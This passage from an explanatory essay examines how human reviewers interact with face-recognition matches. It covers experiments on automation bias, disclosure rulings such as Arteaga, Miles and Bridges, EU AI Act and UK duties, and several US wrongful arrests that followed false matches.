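The people and networks that Phillips and colleagues combined had judged the photographs separately. In practice, a reviewer usually knows what the software decided before looking. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how that knowledge affects people's judgments. They asked 376 volunteers to rate 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, and analysed the answers of 343. Some saw only the faces. The rest also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or from another person. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair marked "same" and half "different", so the labels contained no information.

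| Label | Same-person pairs accepted (%) | Different-person pairs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 19 |
| "Same person" | 72 | 25 |
| "Different people" | 66 | 17 |

Volunteers' false match rate was 25% when faces were labeled "same person" and 17% when they were labeled "different people". The labels had the same effect whether they came from a computer or a person, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people (18%) than computers (8%).

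Howard and colleagues wanted to know whether the labels had distracted people from the faces. They used signal detection theory, which treats a person as having an internal similarity score and a threshold, much like the software. The ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart is

d′ = z(share of same-person pairs accepted) − z(share of different-person pairs accepted),

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. This came to 1.24 with the "same" label and 1.38 with the "different" label, too small a gap to rule out chance. The threshold, however, fell from 0.27 to 0.05. The volunteers saw the faces about as well as before, but needed less similarity to call them a match. Covering part of the face makes people easier to sway, according to Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*.

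Hua and colleagues tested a situation in which following a label is sensible because the system behind it is good. Their 129 participants saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds, gave an answer, saw a face-recognition system's answer, and then answered again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. The real network had made no mistakes, so the researchers planted six, on pairs whose scores were close to its threshold. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.3% on their first answers to 78.9% on their second, but they would have scored 92.3% by always copying the system.

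The participants rejected a good deal of the system's correct advice and accepted some of its wrong advice. The system was wrong 774 times, and in 138 of those cases participants gave up a correct answer to agree with it. They did this in a third of the cases where their first answer was a guess, but in only 7% of those where they felt certain. The participants were not examiners, and they had to answer after the photographs disappeared, which is harder than most real work.

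A reviewer who often overrules a good system can add more errors than they correct. Suppose a system compares 100,000 pairs and gets 100 wrong. If a reviewer corrects 70 of those errors but also overturns 1% of the 99,900 correct results, they add 999 new errors, and the total rises from 100 to 1,029.

Telling reviewers more about the system's answer hasn't solved the problem. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, showed 75 people a FaceNet model's verdicts and, for half of the face pairs, its similarity score as a percentage. The score raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and only because people followed correct advice more often. It did not help people catch the model's mistakes, as one would expect, because a false match also has a high score.

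### Deciding before looking

One remedy is to have the reviewer answer first. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), Kokje, Lermer and colleagues showed 86 people the network's answer only when it differed from their own, and let them change their answer or keep it. Their final answers were right for 93.17% of pairs, slightly more than the network's 92.5%. This was the only arrangement in the experiments in which people and the network together did better than the network alone.

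The average doesn't show the worse result on the 7.5% of pairs that the network got wrong. When people saw the network's verdict from the start, they ended up agreeing with a wrong verdict on 2.12% of all pairs, or 28% of the network's errors. When they answered first, the figure was 2.82%, or 38% of its errors. People who answered first were better at resisting wrong advice when they saw it, but on many of these pairs they had made the same mistake as the network, so no disagreement prompted them to look again.

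As tested, the procedure made people more accurate overall but worse at catching the network's mistakes, which is the reviewer's job. It could still be worth using if reviewers also sent some agreed matches to a specialist.

### Why a resemblance proves so little

A reviewer's agreement with a match adds little independent evidence, because the search returns the people in the gallery who most resemble the suspect. An innocent person is on the list because they look like the culprit, at least by the network's measure, so a reviewer who sees the resemblance is mostly seeing the reason the software returned that person.

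Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of genuine matches and 2% of randomly chosen strangers (these rates are invented). Acceptance is then 45 times as likely for the right person as for a random stranger, which would be strong evidence. But the candidates the software wrongly returns are look-alikes, and if the reviewer accepts 30% of those, acceptance is only three times as likely for the right person as for a wrong candidate. Among 100 candidates, ten of them genuine, the reviewer would accept 9 genuine matches and 27 wrong ones, so three quarters of the confirmed matches would be wrong.

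Witnesses face the same difficulty. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is suing a Florida city on behalf of a man whom police arrested after a false match. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* quotes the ACLU's argument about photo line-ups. Police put the software's candidate among "fillers", innocent people chosen for looking like the candidate, whereas the software chose the candidate for looking like the culprit. A witness who remembers the culprit well may therefore pick the candidate as the closest face, even though the culprit isn't in the line-up. The ACLU is a party to the case and gives no figure for how often this happens, but its reasoning is sound, and the results from the passport office support it.

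A reviewer can better confirm a match with evidence that played no part in the search, such as a work record, a phone's location or a fingerprint. Examining the face closely can also help if the reviewer uses details the network never received, such as a mole too small to show in the crop.

### Adding a second reviewer

Some organisations add another reviewer, and the EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm certain matches. The benefit depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose again that a reviewer accepts 30% of look-alikes, and that the software returns 100 of them. The first reviewer passes 30. If the second has the same error rate and makes independent errors, 30% of those 30, or 9, get through both checks. If the same faces tend to fool both reviewers, the second might accept 21 of the 30. A second reviewer who copied the first would pass all 30.

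People and face-recognition models are unlikely to make mistakes independently. Howard and colleagues cite research in which pairs of people comparing faces did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. They also suggest that people and algorithms may fail on the same faces, because both rely on what faces look like. The later experiment by Kokje and colleagues supports this. Before seeing any verdict, people were wrong on 10.6% of the face pairs that the network got right, but on 25.6% of those it got wrong. The network got only nine pairs wrong, so the exact ratio means little, but independent errors would have given similar rates.

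The second reviewer should at least not know what the first decided, because Howard and colleagues found that a label from another person swayed volunteers as much as one from a computer. Hiding the software's score from both reviewers would help for the same reason, though they would still know that a search had produced the candidate.

### Is it a double standard?

If people can't explain how they recognise faces and often get them wrong, it may seem unfair to demand explanations from a network. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues make this argument about automated decisions in general. They think critics expect too much transparency from machines because they overestimate how much people provide. People justify their decisions by giving reasons, without describing what their neurons did. Zerilli and colleagues argue that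 a machine should only have to give explanations at a similar level, and that regulators needn't insist on an account of its inner workings.

For face recognition, the argument is strong when applied to the parameters. Courts don't ask examiners for brain scans, and a model's 65 million weights would be about as informative. But the argument assumes that the model can produce something like a reason. An examiner can say that the scar above the eyebrow is the same, and a colleague can check it. A similarity score of 0.93 isn't a reason of this kind, and the written explanations that language models produce for matches often mention features that nobody can verify.

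One reply to Zerilli and colleagues is that people can answer questions. A lawyer can ask an examiner whether they saw the software's result first, how long they looked at the photographs and how they explain a difference between the ears. The lawyer can show them another picture and ask whether it changes their mind. Research on verbal overshadowing suggests that the examiner's account of their own perception may be unreliable, but other people can check most of what they say about procedure. A network can't answer such questions, but its supplier and operator can answer many of them, including which version they used and who chose the threshold, so this reply is also an argument for making those people available to the court.

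A model also repeats its errors wherever it is installed, while an examiner's blind spots affect that examiner's own cases. If 40 police forces use the same model and it confuses a particular woman with a suspect, all 40 could get her name from the same photograph. If one border officer wrongly turns a traveller away, the next may let them through, but every gate with the same software and threshold is likely to reject the same pair of photographs. This is a good reason to hold a widely used model to a stricter standard of accuracy than any one person.

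A model is also easier to test than a human examiner because every copy of the same version works the same way. One audit covers them all, although each operator still has to test its own cameras and gallery. Testing one examiner reveals very little about another. Courts therefore have at least as much reason to ask for an examiner's error rate as for a network's, and the rate should be measured on look-alikes. That rate would be more useful to a jury than the examiner's years of experience, which were unrelated to accuracy among the passport staff.

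## What must be disclosed or explained by law?

Most legal duties on face recognition require someone to disclose or check something. These duties help when a model is opaque because a company keeps information about it secret. Few of them help when a model is opaque because of its size, since a court can order a company to hand over documents but can't obtain an explanation that nobody has.

### Thirteen requests in New Jersey

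On 29 November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, hit an employee with a pistol and left with $8,950. Detectives sent a still from a security camera to a state intelligence centre, where an investigator found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives sent their raw footage to the New York Police Department instead. A detective there chose a still, searched the department's databases and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees, one of whom had not been in the shop during the robbery, then each picked Arteaga's photograph out of a set of six.

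Arteaga's lawyers asked the prosecutors for thirteen items about the search. The prosecutors handed over two: the matched photograph with its score, and the first ten candidates for each still. Some stills had two separate sets of candidates, which suggested that New York had searched more than one database or used more than one product. The prosecutors said the defence should subpoena New York for the other eleven items. The trial judge sided with them in May 2022. In her view, the software had only supplied a photograph that resembled the robber, and the witnesses' identifications were the grounds for the arrest.

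An appeal court reversed this in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) and ordered the prosecutors to provide all eleven items. The judges reasoned that if the software had found the wrong man, the witnesses were choosing from photographs that did not include the robber. Details of the search could also show how thorough the police had been and whether another candidate was a better suspect. The judges put the burden on the prosecution because no New Jersey court had found the technology reliable. But they refused to exclude the two witnesses' identifications from the trial.

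The prosecutors then said they couldn't supply the details, largely because the search had taken place in another state, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024). They had not argued this on appeal. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He pleaded guilty to go home to his children, and no court tested the match. Tamar Lerer, who heads the forensic science unit of the state's public defender, told the New Jersey Monitor that prosecutors in other cases were also failing to provide the information. Some suppliers make disclosure harder by having their customers sign non-disclosure agreements.

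### What a defence expert could do with the answers

The table groups the thirteen items by their use to an expert.

| Items the defence requested | What an expert could do with them |
|---|---|
| Product, version and year; results in NIST's tests | Look up how often that version errs, and for whom |
| Error rates and how the supplier measured them | Judge whether they apply to a grainy still |
| Search photograph, before and after editing | See whether the analyst changed the face |
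| Matched photograph, candidate list, scores and their scale | See how close the other candidates came |
| Size, sources and upkeep of the database | Estimate how many strangers would score as high |
| Analyst's report, name and training | Prepare questions for the person who chose the candidate |
| Source code | Look for faults in the cropping, alignment and comparison |
| List of facial measurements and their weights | Nothing, if the product uses a neural network |

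Most of the useful items are ordinary records. Analysts can brighten a still or even change the expression on a face before they search. If only the edited image matched Arteaga, a jury ought to know, and a lawyer can make that point without understanding neural networks.

The last row is based on an outdated picture of the technology. The defence asked which "nodal points" the system measured and how much each one counted. The Appellate Division, citing a law student's 2013 article, described such points as the peaks and valleys of a face. The request would suit Bledsoe's system, which used 20 distances, but a supplier of a neural network has no such list to disclose, even if it wants to cooperate.

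The source code is a harder case. The judges quoted an earlier New Jersey ruling on DNA software, *State v. Pickett* (2021), which called source code "a human-made set of instructions that may contain bugs, glitches, and defects". This is true of the code that crops and aligns a face, where an expert could find a fault. But a face network stores what it has learned in its parameters, and without them the code produces only meaningless embeddings.

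The thirteen items include neither the parameters nor the training photographs, although the defence's own expert called the training data critical. The expert would have learned almost nothing about why Arteaga matched from reading the parameters. Running the network with them would have been far more useful, because the expert could have repeated the comparison, tried other frames from the same footage, covered parts of the face, and measured how often strangers score as high as Arteaga did on stills of similar quality.

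A compiled copy of the product would allow nearly all of this without revealing the code or the parameters, and NIST already tests products that way. So asking to run the same version on photographs of its own choosing would probably have been more useful to the defence than asking for the source code, with less risk to the supplier's trade secrets.

### The Supreme Court narrows the list

New Jersey's Supreme Court took up the question in June 2026, in a case about a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2021. An informant who had not seen the shooting recognised a man in street footage, knew him as "Fat Daddy" and gave the police his Instagram username. A search with the profile photograph led them to Tybear Miles. His lawyer requested the same thirteen items as Arteaga's had, and the trial judge ordered disclosure of all of them.

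In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court and rejected any "mechanical application" of the Arteaga ruling. Prosecutors must still identify the software, its version, the database and the operator, and provide key performance figures. They must also disclose how the police used the software, including the original and edited search photographs and the results. Fasciale expects most cases to require at least these disclosures, which cover most of the table but not its last two rows.

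The court reversed the order to produce the source code and other proprietary information, but left Miles free to ask again. It adopted a procedure from the Pickett ruling, under which anyone who wants to keep information secret must first show good cause. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for the information. The judge considers how specific the request is, whether an expert supports it, and whether a protective order could keep the information from the supplier's competitors.

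Starting with the facts that are easiest to provide is sensible, especially as Miles's lawyer told the court he didn't know whether the source code would help. However, an expert may need to examine a product closely to explain why the defence needs to do so. Arteaga had a detailed declaration from an expert, but a defendant who can't afford an expert may never get past the second step.

The facts that are easy to disclose could matter a great deal to Miles. One search ranked him eighth out of ten candidates. Fasciale first describes the other search as returning five images of Miles in the top five places, and later as matching five other people, which is hard to reconcile. The New Jersey State Police found no record of any request for the case, and the public defender's office thought it very unclear where the results had come from. Disclosing the model's parameters would not resolve any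 of this.

The justices also left it to the trial judge to decide what happens if prosecutors again say they can't get the information. If an order had no consequences, the next defendant would be left without the information, as Arteaga was. Excluding evidence would give prosecutors a strong reason to agree on terms of disclosure with other agencies and suppliers before running a search.

### Evidence that a public body checked for bias

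Disclosure to a defendant comes after an arrest, but British law also requires the police to find out about a system's errors beforehand. South Wales Police scanned crowds in Cardiff with live face recognition in December 2017 and March 2018, and Edward Bridges challenged this in court. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal for England and Wales ruled in his favour on three of five grounds.

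One of these was the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010. It requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, in this case on grounds of race and sex. Bridges's lawyers argued that the force had never properly found out whether the software discriminated, though they did not claim that it did.

The force used NEC's NeoFace Watch. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who later co-wrote Kim and colleagues' survey, gave evidence for Bridges that accuracy depends heavily on the training photographs and that the force seemed not to know what these were. Paul Roberts, who worked for an NEC subsidiary, replied that the training set had roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. He said its exact make-up, size and sources were commercially sensitive and NEC would not release them. Jain answered that nobody could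 verify Roberts's description without those details.

The judges declined to decide which of the two men was right. They accepted that NEC's refusal "may be understandable", but held that it did not allow a public authority to meet "its own, non-delegable, duty". They didn't order NEC to disclose anything, so a police force that can't get an answer from its supplier has to test the product itself, have someone else test it, or look for another supplier.

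South Wales Police also relied on an officer's count of alerts over about a year. Of 208 false alerts, 98.5% were for people he classed as white north European, almost the same share as among the 82 correct alerts, and he concluded that he had seen no bias. The Court of Appeal found that the count didn't show whether the software was biased, because the force had deleted the images of people who set off no alert and so didn't know who had walked past the cameras. About three of the false alerts, or 1.5%, were for everyone else. That is less than a third of their share of the crowd if they made up 5% of it, but three times their share if they made up 0.5%.

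The same figures show that 82% of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66% of those for men. According to the officer, some of the women's false alerts involved two people whose generic features made them easy to match. That may explain the difference, but it would also need a proper test.

The force's other defence was that officers check every match before acting on it. This safeguard had impressed the lower court but not the appeal judges, since people also make mistakes in identifying faces, and the force cannot learn whether its software is biased by checking each match.

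The force should have taken reasonable steps to find out, before and during the trial, either directly or through "independent verification". The judges did not prescribe a method. Jain thought that someone had to analyse the training set, which would help to find the cause of a disparity. A black-box test with volunteers is a more direct way to answer the main question, because a balanced training set doesn't guarantee equal error rates. The National Physical Laboratory later ran such a test on NeoFace for this force and London's.

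*Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) treats the case as a decision about whether the government or the person affected must test a government algorithm. Bridges could not have tested the algorithm himself, so the court surely put the burden in the right place. But the duty concerns only how a public body reaches a decision, and once the body has rigorously considered the evidence, it can decide how much weight that evidence deserves. A police force can also comply without anyone understanding how the network compares faces.

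### UK law in late 2026

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the next big challenge, against the September 2024 face-recognition policy of London's Metropolitan Police. The force had stopped Thompson in February 2024 after its system matched him to a picture of his brother. In April 2026 the judges Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

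The court had to decide whether the Met Police's policy set clear enough limits on where and when officers could use live face recognition, and whom they could look for. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The network's accuracy was hardly in dispute, and the judges described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted" (*Court challenge over Met Police's use of live facial recognition lost*). The ruling therefore helps a police force defend its published rules, but does little to clarify what the force must know or disclose about its software.

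More specific duties may follow. On 4 November 2026 the government announced a law on police face recognition in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*. Independent testers would have to check any such technology for bias by age, gender and race, and forces would have to show evidence of the testing, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. This would turn the general duty to make enquiries into a specific one that the watchdog could enforce.

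None of this was law by mid-November. The government plans to use the Police Reform Bill, which ministers had not yet laid before Parliament when William Webster, who oversees police biometrics, responded in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He welcomed the plan but asked who would decide whether a particular technology works well enough, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. Until Parliament acts, police forces remain subject to what the Home Office calls a "vast patchwork" of rules, including the equality duty, data protection law and human rights law.

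The quality of the tests will matter as much as the requirement to run them. The Home Office described its replacement search algorithm as tested and "without bias", but no test of limited size can prove that an algorithm has no bias. The announcement also gives people no right to learn how a system matched them.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its high-risk category includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing them with a database, as when police search mugshots. Systems that only confirm a claimed identity are not in this group, so the Act offers little to a traveller rejected by a passport gate.

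| Article | Who owes what | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Supplier writes technical documentation | "before that system is placed on the market" |
| 13 | Supplier informs the deployer, such as a police force | "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" |
| 14 | Two people confirm an identification | "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" |
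| 26 | Police limit later searches of recorded images | no adverse decision "based solely on the output" |
| 86 | Deployer explains its decision to the person affected | "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" |

The technical documentation must describe the system's general logic, the origin of its training data and the results of its tests. It would have answered many of Jain's questions about NeoFace. But the supplier prepares it for regulators, who must protect trade secrets, so a defendant can't simply ask for a copy. When an outside body assesses a system, it can also demand access to the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", but only after other reasonable means of checking have failed. This order seems right because tests and training records are likely to reveal more than the model itself.

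Article 13 looks like the strongest demand for an understandable model, but how much it requires depends on the meaning of "interpret". A supplier can comply by publishing good error rates if the word means knowing how far to trust a score of 0.93 at a given threshold, but no ordinary face network could comply if it means knowing why the network produced that score. The weaker reading is more likely, because the same article requires information relevant to explaining an output only "where applicable". The instructions to deployers must also give the system's accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

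The two people who confirm a match must have suitable competence, training and authority. They must confirm it separately, which is valuable because people tend to follow a verdict they have already seen. But in police, migration and border work, where a mistake can lead to someone being detained, EU or national law can waive the need for a second person if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

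Police who search recorded images for a particular suspect or convicted person need authorisation from a judge or a similar authority, at the latest within 48 hours. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence. A search like the one that found Arteaga, for an unknown robber on a shop's camera, would probably fall under this exception. Police must still record every search in the case file, which helps against the most basic kind of secrecy, in which the defence doesn't know that a search took place.

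Article 86 gives people the right to have whoever used the system explain its role and the "main elements of the decision". A police force could probably comply by writing that the software ranked a man third out of twenty, two officers compared the photographs and a witness then picked him out. That is much more than Arteaga got at first, but it does not explain why the network ranked the man third. Other laws can also restrict the right, for instance in police work.

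Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category of system. The amending law entered into force in July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay covers the documentation, the information for deployers, the two-person check and the limits on later searches. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act but applies only to high-risk systems, so people probably can't use it before the other duties begin.

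The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. Nobody may build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and only under national law and with authorisation. These rules restrict what people do with a network, and would apply even if every parameter were public and easy to understand.

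### A right to a glass box

A more ambitious proposal addresses scale as well as secrecy. In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) argue that criminal courts should presume in favour of AI systems that lawyers, judges and jurors can fully understand. They define a black box as a system that is too complicated to understand or kept secret, and they include face recognition. Garrett is a law professor at Duke University, and Rudin is the computer scientist who argued against explaining black boxes after the fact.

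Garrett and Rudin's legal argument depends on their claim that an AI system does not have to be opaque to be as accurate as possible. American defendants have constitutional rights to due process and to challenge the evidence against them. Judges have been reluctant to enforce these rights against AI systems, partly because they assume that opaque systems are more accurate and that the public would lose something if prosecutors could not use them. If Garrett and Rudin are right, the state has no good reason to prefer an opaque system, and it should have to justify any exception.

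The technical claim is much easier to defend for a tool like COMPAS, which uses a limited set of facts about a person, than for one that analyzes photographs. A juror could not fully understand even RRFNet, because its score is made of many small opaque comparisons. A strict right to a glass box would therefore keep every accurate face-recognition network out of criminal cases. Some people would welcome that result, but they should defend it as a ban.

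A weaker version of the right is more practical. If two products are equally accurate on the kind of photographs a police force searches with, the force should buy the one that reveals more about how it reaches its results, or explain why it didn't. The state would still bear the burden of justification, as Garrett and Rudin want, and suppliers would have a reason to build more transparent products.

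### Validated performance instead

The main alternative is to let courts rely on a system that nobody can explain, provided that independent tests show how often it is wrong. Forensic science has a precedent. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology considered methods such as fingerprint comparison, in which the examiner's judgement is a kind of black box. It concluded that only studies in which many examiners judge samples with known answers can show that such a method is valid. For fingerprints, it found that the rate of false matches could be as high as one in 306 according to one study and one in 18 according to another.

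Courts could demand the same of a face network, and it would be easier to supply because every copy of a given version behaves alike. The test would have to use conditions like those in the case, since an error rate from sharp mugshots is of little use to a jury considering a grainy still that an analyst has edited. Someone other than the supplier should run the test, and the jury should hear how often the system wrongly returns a stranger when the right person is missing from the gallery.

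Garrett and Rudin reply, with good reason, that an error rate is an average. A defendant wants to know about one match, and a system that is wrong once in a thousand searches may have been wrong this time. An explanation might show that the match score came from a shadow. But saliency maps and written explanations are not yet reliable enough to settle this, and a court that trusted them could become more confident in a false match. The defence would do better if it could run the product itself and examine the candidate list and the original photographs.

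Relying on validation at trial leaves a gap, because rules about scientific evidence can't do much if the software's result never becomes evidence. In both New Jersey cases, the prosecutors treated the match as a lead and meant to present only the identifications that followed, so the trial judge in Arteaga's case saw no need for a hearing on the software's reliability. Police therefore need to have their systems tested before they search, and prosecutors need to tell the defence about every search that led to a suspect, whether or not they plan to mention it in court.

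## Who answers for a wrong match?

A false match harms someone only after people have acted on it. A company has to sell the software, a police force or shop has to set it up, and somebody has to decide what to do about the face it returns. A judge usually also has to sign a warrant before police can arrest a suspect at home in another state. Blaming the software is pointless because, as Vagle (2026) stresses in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, AI systems have no agency of their own.

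### Who chooses what

Courts, regulators and journalists can examine every choice in this table without understanding a single parameter.

| Who | What they choose | What an investigator can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training photographs and training method | Counts of photographs by group, error rates in tests |
| Vendor | Default threshold, claims about accuracy | Contracts and manuals, compared with independent tests |
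| Police force or shop | Gallery, minimum image quality, training, policy | Written rules, search logs, a sample of the images |
| Officer | What to do with a candidate | The case file, and the calls nobody made |
| Judge | Whether to sign the warrant | The sworn application |

The same company may be both developer and vendor, and a customer can make a choice that the vendor would otherwise make. When UK police chiefs lowered the match threshold on their search software to get more leads, they became responsible for the additional wrong matches it returned.

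A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet allows police to use only algorithms that NIST has evaluated and requires them to keep records of every search. It also requires a minimum accuracy for all demographic groups, but leaves the percentage blank for each agency to fill in. An agency that wrote in 99% would still have to decide how to measure accuracy, because the error rate depends on the threshold, the gallery and the photographs.

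### Robert Dillon

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had allegedly tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's. They had grainy surveillance footage. An investigator at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, a separate agency, ran stills from it through face-recognition software, which returned Robert Dillon, reportedly as a 93% match.

The first thing to check was the image. An agency can set a minimum quality for search photographs and refuse to search with anything worse, or at least warn detectives that a poor image makes the result less reliable. The second was the similarity score. It is not a probability, but "93%" looks like one, and a detective who read it that way would have thought there was only a 7% chance of having the wrong man.

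Dillon lived and worked more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach. He could have driven there in about five hours, so the distance doesn't prove he was innocent. But it gave the detectives an obvious reason to check, before arresting him, where he had been at the time of the crime. An employer, a bank or a phone company might have been able to tell them.

Police arrested a Florida man, who told them how far away he had been. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, a face-recognition match was the key evidence they used against his alibi. It was poor evidence against an alibi, because an innocent look-alike with a true alibi could match just as well.

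The authorities later cleared Dillon. In June 2026 he sued the Jacksonville Beach police and others with the help of the ACLU, which alleges that the police let the software "stand in for an investigation". In 2025 T.K. Waters, the sheriff whose office ran the search, said he would probably throw out of his office anyone who offered him a face-recognition hit as probable cause, the level of suspicion US law requires for an arrest.

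### Jalil Richardson

Waters's own office was responsible for the next case. In April 2025 a man bought a car from someone he had met in a grocery store parking lot in Jacksonville, learned that it was stolen and reported it. Investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through face-recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match.

Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. His time cards showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville, so a call to his employer could have ended the case. The investigators had time to call, since the arrest came roughly ten months after the sale. Instead, they showed a photo line-up to the witness and the witness's brother. Reason found no investigative steps other than the search and the line-up.

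Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He told a local television station that he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

The sheriff's office replied that face recognition is "just one tool in a large toolbox" and that it would be wrong to assume it was the deciding factor. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, proposes a useful test for such claims, which is to remove the name the software suggested from the file and ask what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime. In Richardson's case, the line-up must be removed too, because without the search the investigators would have had no reason to include his photograph. The detectives may sincerely have thought that the line-up decided the matter, but no reliable evidence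 that has become public would still connect him to the crime.

### More arrests far from home

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in custody over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the face-recognition search and passed the result to Fargo police. Detective Lucas Heck of the Fargo police then sought a nationwide warrant, and federal marshals arrested her in July 2025. After her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee, prosecutors dismissed the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. Her $10 million lawsuit alleges that she did not resemble the woman in the surveillance footage and that no bank witness had identified her, according to Wendela's summary in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*.

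The city and Heck deny that he presented Lipps as positively identified or that he did no further investigation. They accept that the arrest may have been a mistake, but say they broke no law.

Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 over withdrawals from banks in Maryland, where her lawyers say she had never been. Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error* relays the account of the ACLU, which represents her. The banks sent the suspect's picture to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search and sent back Williams's name. A detective then applied for a warrant, claiming to have confirmed the identification by comparing two photographs. Williams wants Maryland police to stop relying on searches by outsiders, and to stop arresting people when the only support for a match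 is one person's agreement with it.

By June 2026 the ACLU had counted at least 15 people whom US police had wrongly arrested since 2019 after false matches, including Dillon and Richardson. It had counted 14 that April, with Williams as the fourteenth. The count covers only publicly known cases, so it can't show how often such arrests happen. It may leave out people who plead guilty to get out of jail and people whose records a court has sealed. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, September 2026) describes another wrongful arrest in Jacksonville, of a 38-year-old father whom Payne calls "Nick". A judge had ordered the authorities to expunge his case.

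### What the Kentucky court decided

A federal court in Kentucky has begun to consider whether a detective is liable for such an arrest. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* sets out the facts as they appear in the court papers. In August 2024 a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence. The teller thought his driving licence looked fake and turned him away. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's cameras through a face-recognition system, which linked it to a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile under a third name. Both Osorio and the suspect were Black men with facial hair, but the pictures in the court file show different head shapes, haircuts, features and skin tones.

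Kilmer swore in a criminal complaint that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools" and that it matched the video. He didn't mention face recognition. Osorio lived in Nebraska. Police arrested him in Florida on 9 January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he got bail on 24 January. Prosecutors dropped the case that May, after he showed that he had been working in Nebraska when the man went to the bank.

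Osorio sued Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing and asked the judge to rule for him on the written pleadings alone. Kilmer relied partly on qualified immunity, which protects US officials from paying damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right. He argued that no earlier case had declared it unconstitutional to rely only on face recognition.

On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused the request. He wrote that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. He thought Osorio needed no earlier case about face recognition, because any reasonable officer would know that such an arrest was unlawful. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each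 passer-by, and then tells a court that "investigative tools" identified the culprit. Meredith accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but he objected to trusting either without question.

Meredith has not found that Kilmer did any of this. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The evidence may show that Kilmer did more to check the match than Osorio claims, in which case Kilmer could still get immunity. Nobody has awarded Osorio any money, and a ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts. Meredith also did not decide how accurate the software was, and he could rule on the detective's conduct without knowing why the network had linked the two faces.

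The Florence police's written policy mattered more. It treated a match as a lead that could not establish probable cause without further investigation, and Meredith reasoned that this had put Kilmer on notice. This reasoning suggests that a policy can help a plaintiff, as evidence of what the officer knew, even if it offers little else to the person arrested. Under a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), for example, a proven violation can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges.

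### Detroit's rules and a line-up that protected an officer

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting in 2020 after a false match. In 2024 the city settled his lawsuit for $300,000 and accepted new rules. Detectives may not hold a line-up based only on a match, or seek a warrant based only on a match and a witness's choice from such a line-up. They must document independent, reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review it. If the line-up really was the only other step in Richardson's case, these rules would have barred his arrest in Jacksonville.

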